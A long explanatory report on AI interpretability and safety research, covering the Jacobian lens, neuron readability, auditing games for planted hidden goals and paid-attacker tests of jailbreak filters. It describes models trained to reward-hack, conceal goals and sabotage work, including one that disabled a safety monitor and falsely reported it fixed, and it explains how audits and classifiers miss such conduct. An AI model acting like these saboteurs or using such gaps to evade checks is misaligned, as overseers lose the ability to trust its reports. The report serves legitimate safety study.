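In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study that found readable concepts inside the company's commercial models without relying on autoencoders. Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it goes on to say them.

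A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of activations that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights, W_U, turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model is likely to write next.

The researchers wanted the same kind of readout from the middle of the stack. They measured how a small change to the activations h at layer ℓ would alter the final activations, both for the current token and for all later ones. They averaged the effect over a thousand varied texts to get a table Jℓ, and calculated

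softmax(W_U · norm(Jℓ h))

Here norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. In a single text, an activation might push the model towards a word for reasons specific to that text. Averaging across texts leaves the words that the activation tends to make the model produce.

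When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49 without writing out any steps. The lens picked up the steps inside the model in the order the arithmetic requires, with 21 reaching the top of the list first, 42 a few layers later, and 49 last.

A readout like this could still play no part in the answer, so the researchers also tested whether changing the model's activations changed its answer. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

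Across 50 questions of this kind, such a swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model worked out the animal first, and that the swap didn't work just because the "ant" pattern already contained some of the pattern for "6".

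The researchers then asked whether these word patterns do anything that the rest of the network could not. They built a representation of each concept by a different method and split it into a part that they could express as a mixture of a few word patterns, and a remainder. They call the space of such mixtures the J-space. The J-space part was small, with about 6–7% of the variation in one experiment and 10–15% in another. They then swapped each part separately:

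| Part of the concept swapped | Model named the new concept | Model reasoned to the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first column counts trials in which the new concept entered the model's five most likely replies, and the second counts trials in which the new answer came first. The small J-space part produced most of the effect in both columns. The last row suggests that even the rest acted mainly by feeding back into the J-space.

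Several different processes can use the same pattern. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to three separate questions. This result was less reliable than the others. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, and 101 times when its strength was doubled. Most failures occurred when the original concept had barely appeared in the lens before the swap, as with number words.

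Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience. It holds that the brain does most of its processing unconsciously, while a small shared store holds the few things a person can report and reason about. The J-space is similarly small, with about 25 active word patterns at a time, and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

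The study also found that removing word patterns harmed flexible work more than routine work. When the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each position across many layers, Sonnet 4.5 lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text or pick answers out of a passage. It did much better on mathematical word problems when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because the intermediate steps were then in the text.

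The paper claims that language models have several functions of a global workspace, but not that they reproduce the brain's architecture, and it takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. *J-Space*, an independent walk-through, agrees that the results don't settle the question of experience. It also reproduces a small example on an open model, which provides a modest outside check on the method, but the main figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

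The lens is attractive for safety work because it can show what a model has not said. It picked up words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to write malicious code. The researchers also used their findings to change behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not directly train it in how to act when uninterrupted. Its conduct still improved. Words like "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens during ordinary tasks, and most of the improvement vanished when the researchers removed them. This is the kind of practical success DeepMind's team had asked for, because the theory predicted an effect that might easily not have occurred.

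The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts from the first third of the network are mostly noise. According to the paper, it captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely.

A deeper limit is that the lens can miss routine work. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with fixed line lengths, it breaks each line in roughly the right place, so it must be keeping some count of the characters. Yet numbers appear in the lens only when someone asks about the count. If training made some form of deception equally routine, the lens might not show it either. A suspicious word in the lens is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of suspicious words is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

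### Are neurons readable after all?

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had given up on neurons too early. He had helped convince the field that neurons were unreadable, and he co-wrote the 2020 work that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research.

His main comparison concerns GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, the company used GPT-4 to analyse what individual GPT-2 neurons respond to (Willison, 2023). According to *LLM Explains Neurons in LLMs*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, which was then scored on how well it predicted the neuron's activity on new text. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons that year, or about 5,200. With modern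 AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

A sample of 500 is large enough to give a useful estimate, even for a network of 307,200 neurons. The standard error for a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 2 percentage points when *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 500. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the true figure probably lies between 66% and 74%. Even 66% is nearly 40 times the earlier result.

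The sampling formula assumes that every neuron was labelled correctly, but most of the uncertainty comes from the labelling. If a stricter judge rejected a third of the neurons that Cammarata counts as having one main meaning, the figure would fall from 70% to about 47%, a drop almost six times the margin of error.

Cammarata's new reading of the cat-and-car neuron shows how much depends on the judge. He now thinks it detects V shapes. It also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a snail's shell or the blunter face of a dobermann. The V-shape label is better than one that only fits the original pictures, because it also accounts for what the neuron ignores. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

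Other cases are harder to judge. One language neuron responds to the letters "iy", to "diy", and to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out from its first meaning to related ones as it learns. He counts this as one main meaning with offshoots, while someone else could reasonably count two. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda considers the definition too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

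A person who looks hard enough for a common theme will often find one, even among unrelated examples. A useful baseline would be how often judges find "one main meaning" in neurons from a network with random weights, or in examples mixed together from several neurons. A label would also be more convincing if it let someone predict the neuron's activity on new text, which was the test in 2023.

Some independent work supports one part of Cammarata's argument, his view that networks group things for a reason. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found that the odd combinations of meaning in language models are not random, and that the same ones turn up in models with different designs and training. But Gong and colleagues still describe the combinations as superposition, and they say the associations behind them are not yet fully intelligible.

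The claim about newer models rests on less published evidence. A neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats each direction, or "pole", separately. In an early check of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns that readers should therefore not treat the figures as a rise from 1.7% to 90% on a single scale. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, but he has left the details to a companion paper. He expects larger models to be easier to read because they have enough neurons for each to have a narrower job.

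Some people at OpenAI were delighted, and one employee thought the essay might come to be seen as a major moment in the history of science. Many interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful early response, cautions that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them.

Nanda's main objection is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Researchers could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a real computation may involve hundreds of neurons at once.

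Cammarata expects the network's size to help. He compares the task to a crossword, in which every solved clue limits the possible answers to its neighbours, and thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to pick a vague concept like "deception" out of a mass of unknown neurons. This is almost the opposite of DeepMind's advice to begin with a particular problem. But the map has to be nearly complete before anyone can use it to rule out hidden plans. Frontier models have millions of neurons, and in a model with five million, an unexplained 2–4% would be 100,000 to 200,000 neurons. Cammarata also suggests that reading neurons might be most of what the field needs, but he calls this "highly speculative".

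## Finding a hidden goal that was planted on purpose

When an audit finds no hidden goal in an ordinary model, the model may not have one, or the audit may have missed it. Researchers test their methods against a known answer by building model organisms, a name that Transformer traces to the fruit fly and other species that biologists find easy to study. In an auditing game, one group secretly trains a flaw into a model, and others try to identify it.

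### The game of March 2025

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They planted in a language model the goal of getting high scores from the reward model, which grades answers during reinforcement learning, even where flaws in the reward model favor things users don't want. In effect, they gave the language model a lasting tendency toward reward hacking.

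Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, describes the training in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about "reward model sycophants", AI systems that do whatever reward models favour. They then trained it to show some of the habits the documents described, and it picked up the others without further training. This suggests it had learned a general aim, not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the goal.

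Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful teams inspected features that a sparse autoencoder picked out of the model's activations, one of several techniques in the game.

Marks and colleagues also introduced an unusual way to question a model, in which the auditor has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

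Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can find a hidden goal of this kind, but four attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often they would. An exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams studied the same model.

### Agents that can play again

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and differ in skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes AI agents that can repeat the same investigation from scratch as often as researchers like.

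One of these agents investigated the model from the March game. It could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one successful run, the agent examined the model's internals, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by asking it.

On its own, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Combining the findings is itself hard. If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

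Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. The search may have helped because the invented documents spelled out the goal. If a model developed a goal during reinforcement learning, its training data might contain no such description. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may be higher than they would be with other models.

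The auditing agent that Anthropic introduced with Claude 4 found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

### Whether internal tools beat questioning

AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, offers a much broader comparison. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with 14 planted behaviours among them. One version flatters users, another favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

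The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them only good answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or by using a tougher method, called KTO, that also penalised answers that did.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which comes to more than 11,000 investigations. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. These are some of the results:

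| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Has the target continue many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User's voice with a helper model | Has the target write many messages as the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Supplies the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing agent | Show how the target behaved in standard test scenarios | 30.9% |
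| Honesty steering | Changes the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second AI model to write many different prompts, and none of them examined the target's internals. Without the second model, they did no better than ordinary chat. Plain text completion was useful, but in two thirds of the runs that offered it, the agent never used it.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that internal tools beat ordinary chat only on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, internal tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more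 than 2.1 points.

Despite these averages, internal tools helped a great deal in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone asked about specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which picked up features related to AI governance, raised that to eight. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14, but two of the questioning tools each reached 15.

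In another case, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests. The agent asked the model some general questions about puzzles and code but missed the cheating. An auditor can therefore find a clue inside a model without understanding what it means.

### False alarms and clean models

In these tests, the agent's instructions were to look for a planted behaviour. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the run counted as a full success if any of them was right, even if the other nine were false accusations. Honesty steering in particular made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

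False alarms matter more when hidden goals are rare. Suppose that one model in 100 has a hidden goal, and that an audit detects 90% of these models but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 99, so only about one in 12 flagged models would have a hidden goal. An auditing game can't measure how often false alarms occur if every model in it has a hidden goal.

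Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and kept two harmless versions for comparison. The saboteurs deleted data or made damaging changes to code, mostly in tasks connected with Anthropic. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It removed the monitor's ability to detect bad behaviour and reported the problem fixed.

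An automated auditor tested all five models with the settings Anthropic uses before a release. Samuel Bowman, who reviews such audits at the company, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

Someone guessing at random would label all five correctly about once in 32 attempts. But Bowman also found explicit examples of sabotage by all three guilty models, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. His doubts about the harmless models also had some basis, because one had given a clearly false report while monitoring another AI.

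Without Bowman, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of them. The average scores for the other two saboteurs were much like those of the harmless models. System cards report similar averages, so a person needs to read the worst transcripts as well. Treutlein and colleagues add that the auditor would have caught all three by itself if the comparison had been with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less than the harmless models in the game.

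The sabotaging models had not learned to hide from auditors. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a harder test. Auditors who could only question the models missed a narrow planted loyalty, and some models without that loyalty also gave answers that looked loyal.

### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

Hubinger thinks the misalignment found so far has been the easy kind. Models have written their bad intentions in their chains of thought or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. He expects more capable models to hide their aims better, especially if companies train them to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business for profit. Gathering resources and influence would then help a model succeed in training.

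A planted goal may also be unusually easy to detect in a model's internals. In one type of model organism, the model has a secret word that it must not say. Auditors can look for concepts that are active as the model begins its reply but are unrelated to the conversation, because the secret word is often among them. The cause of a natural fault may be harder to find this way, because it may already be part of the conversation.

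In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that look inside a model help to explain faults that nobody planted. For example, Google's open model Gemma had to explain a short computer program containing a function with two inputs, called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function could produce. The names had misled it, because when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

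The researchers gave an AI agent transcripts of many such faults and asked it whether a particular change to the prompt would make a difference. Sometimes the agent could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. All three types of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours, but here none improved the agent's predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three AI companies.

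The tools often detected both the cause and the fault but not the connection between them. The tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the model's behaviour. This is a strong reason not to assume that success on planted quirks will carry over to other faults. But most of these faults were ordinary mistakes or odd habits, and a model with a lasting secret goal might well keep thinking about it in unrelated conversations. Internal tools could then be more useful than they were in this test.

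How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool can find it. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find in some models than in others. When they mixed a quirk into a model's normal post-training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, it was often among the hardest to find.

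They also trained fresh models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of tests on these new models, compared with 41.1% for models that had learned it directly. The best results with internal tools generally required comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was added, and auditors of a real frontier model may have no suitable earlier version.

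Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models with planted decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities. Their conversation scores had fallen to 85.7% of the unmodified model's, and their written reasoning had become much less natural. The researchers retrained the models with a gentler method. Where this restored more of a model's general ability, a tool that translates activations into words also tended to reveal more about the hidden rule. A tool may therefore do poorly on a model organism because training damaged the model, not only because the tool is weak.

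Model organisms are still useful because researchers know the right answer and can repeat the test. Such tests showed that pooling many runs triples an agent's success rate, and that a tool that looks useful by itself may not help an investigator. Audits of ordinary models could not have shown this, since nobody knows what those audits missed. Hubinger also wants to use model organisms to study dangers before they appear in real models. He suspects that once people can no longer judge a model's alignment directly, the strongest evidence that a training method is safe will come from trying it on model organisms first.

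### What a fairer test would include

A fairer auditing game would mix models that have a planted behaviour with models that don't, without telling the auditors how many there are of each, and would count false positives as well as successes. It would plant the same behaviour by several methods, in models that otherwise kept their normal abilities. Some of these models should be good at hiding the behaviour and at recognising tests, and the game should also include behaviours that nobody planted.

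Natural behaviours are hard to include because they lack the known answer that makes a model organism useful. Researchers can get around this by finding a natural behaviour with a slow, thorough method and then checking whether a faster method finds it too. Kane, Jiao and colleagues did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), after first testing their method on planted behaviours.

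The researchers began with five models that misbehaved only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review their answers, and five similar models without this behavior. One of the misbehaving models, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten ways of tricking the models into revealing the misbehavior. Both groups appeared to reveal it at indistinguishable rates, so this kind of questioning could not tell them apart.

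The researchers then trained each model briefly on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small, random part of the adjustable weights. A small change may be enough for a model that already has the behaviour in some situations, because it only needs to extend it to others, while a clean model has to learn it from the beginning. Neither model learns the behaviour if training changes too few weights, and both learn it if training changes all of them.

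To measure this, they compared limited training with full training:

R = (behaviour score after training a fraction *p* of the weights) ÷ (score after training all of them)

An R close to 1 at a small *p* suggests the model already had the behaviour. For most planted behaviours, guilty and clean models differed most when *p* was between 3% and 10%. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviours but did not match them exactly.

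The natural example came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Other researchers had used an automated search to find prompts that made it claim to have run code when it had not. The same search had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours, which matched the results of the much larger search.

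Researchers have yet to compare the method with other auditing techniques in a realistic audit. It also relies on the auditor to provide examples of the suspected behaviour, or something close to it, so it can't test for a goal that nobody has thought of.

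## Jailbreak defences tested by paid attackers

An AI system with no hidden goals can still do great harm if it helps the wrong person. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or computer break-ins, but jailbreaks can get around that training. In January 2025 Anthropic described a second defence, a pair of filters that work alongside the model. Anthropic had already paid outsiders to try to break the filters.

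### How the filters work

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe filters meant to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with written rules, called a constitution, about what the model may and may not discuss. One version allows explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry, but forbids help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. Anthropic's own summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the simpler example of allowing a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

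To get many examples of both kinds, the researchers had a language model without safety training write questions covering all the rules, with harmful and harmless answers to each. They also translated and paraphrased this material and rewrote it in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the filters would learn to recognise forbidden subjects even when disguised. Finally, they added ordinary questions written by contractors, to teach the filters what to allow.

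They trained two classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, on these examples. The first checks the user's message. The second checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Because this check doesn't need a finished answer, users can start reading immediately. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

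### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic recruited its attackers through HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 actively took part. They had to find a single jailbreak to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic told them how the defences worked, offered up to $15,000 for each report, and paid out $95,000 in all. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

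An AI grader scored each answer against what an unprotected model would write, and counted it as a success if it earned at least half as many points. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and only nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even by combining several jailbreaks. A programming error had made one report appear to succeed completely, because it let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer.

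The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different layers of protection switched on. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input filter reduced it to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because many attackers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful.

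Willison was disappointed that the contest looked only for a universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a gap. Sharma and colleagues chose to test for universal jailbreaks because a beginner would need help with nearly every step of making such a weapon and could not tell which answers were wrong. If an attacker got detailed answers 60% of the time, as the best participant did, and a project had ten independent steps, the attacker would get all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Willison's objection still matters for experts, who may need help with only one or two steps.

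This prototype's bigger weakness was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product. Anthropic then built a less strict version that needed less computation and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. The filters reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. This version was practical to use, but the test relied on a fixed set of prompts, which can't adapt to a defence as a paid attacker can.

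### What the public challenge broke

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got past all eight questions. On the last two days four participants did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

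The filters failed after less effort than the prototype had withstood, though the two contests used different questions. The challenge also made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader told attackers whether each answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses it found.

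### A cheaper successor

The first filters checked the question and the answer separately, so they could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both together. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange first and passes only the suspicious ones to the larger one. The smaller classifier can be overcautious because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

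In the final version, the first check is a probe on the model's own activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines their two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Higher scores mean that harm is more likely. Suppose a chemistry student's question gets 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the student would get an answer if the threshold were zero. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped for this sort of monitor, one that takes little compute, when it gave up on reading whole networks.

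Cunningham and colleagues paid attackers to test each design, and counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack got at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | High-risk flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
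| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to verify. Anthropic says the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version. It also says that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the old design again, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the fall about a third.

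The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours. At the old filters' rate, they would have found about 3.7. If flaws turn up independently, the chance of finding one or none at that rate is e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%, so luck could explain the difference. Across the three newer designs, attackers found eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps, although the questions and rewards changed between some rounds.

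No paid attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system. None had found one for the previous design either, but experts outside the reward scheme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak in one contest is therefore weak evidence of what more skilled attackers could do.

Successful attacks can also make the model less useful. Two attacks of the kind that got past the old filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% and 49%, so an attacker may get a wrong answer. The researchers find this only somewhat reassuring, because the drop varied so much that someone could probably find an attack that reduces performance less.

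### What a small refusal rate adds up to

The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of harmless requests, the improved version 0.38%, and the 2026 system 0.05%.

Even 500 false alarms are a lot if real attacks are rare, because they can then outnumber the attacks the filters catch, as in audits for hidden goals. If the filters also blocked 95 genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, 84% of the 595 blocked requests would be harmless. A company that banned everyone whose request was blocked would mostly ban innocent people.

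False refusals also mainly affect people who work in the subjects the filters cover. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If one request in a hundred concerned chemistry or biology, and all 500 false refusals fell on those 10,000 requests, the filters would refuse one in 20 of them. A chemist could then switch to another company's model because of an overall refusal rate that most users never notice.

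### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, attacks the defences of several companies and records how long its experts take. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The time this takes has risen sharply for some of them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives further figures from the institute's red team, which he leads:

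| What the institute compared | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart (biology) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Different subjects on one model | 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biology) |
| Recent models from different developers (biology) | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row shows roughly a 40-fold improvement, but it covers only two models. The experts had to invent a new attack to break the later model, while an attack that was already public worked on the earlier one, so part of the gap reflects a known weakness the earlier model's developer had not fixed.

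The other rows show that resistance to attack depends heavily on where a developer puts its effort. Most of the investment has gone into biology, and a model that resists for hours there may fail within minutes on other subjects. More capable models did not resist attacks much better. In one public competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the gains mainly to the work companies put into their defences.

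A novice would probably need far longer than these experts, who also get help that no real attacker has. For its biology tests, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. But one person can find a jailbreak and share it with thousands. Davies calls the time taken to find a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric", and thinks the field is a long way from stopping determined attackers, who improve as the defences do. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

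Developers' defences against jailbreaks differed widely by mid-2026, according to a test by the nonprofit FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks, all built from publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The testers found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, the first at a cost of about $58, and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first at about $278. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

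These were basic attacks, and experts can do better. GPT-5.6 was among the best-defended models on the market, but according to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for it reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the particular ones the institute reported.

### GPT-5.5 and the unchecked final version

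OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what its system card called the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date". The institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and found that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI offered a version to the general public and relied on its safeguards to withhold this kind of help from ordinary users.

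The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that took the model many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But The Decoder explains that the version OpenAI gave the institute was misconfigured, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked.

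OpenAI says its own outside testers confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That may well be true, and the company also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for it, and argues that no developer should have the final say on whether such a model is safe to release. Fixing the reported jailbreaks also doesn't show how long testers would take to find another. Showing that would have required a new attack on the final version, which the institute never got to make.

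OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through this one layer of the defences has fallen nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

Meanwhile, a successful jailbreak has become more dangerous. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, needed just over five hours to solve a simulated network attack that had taken the institute five months to prepare. The simulation had no human defenders, so a real network might be harder to break into. Even so, the need for six hours of expert work would deter someone who wanted abilities like these much less than someone who wanted a model from 2024.

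### What the filters cannot protect against

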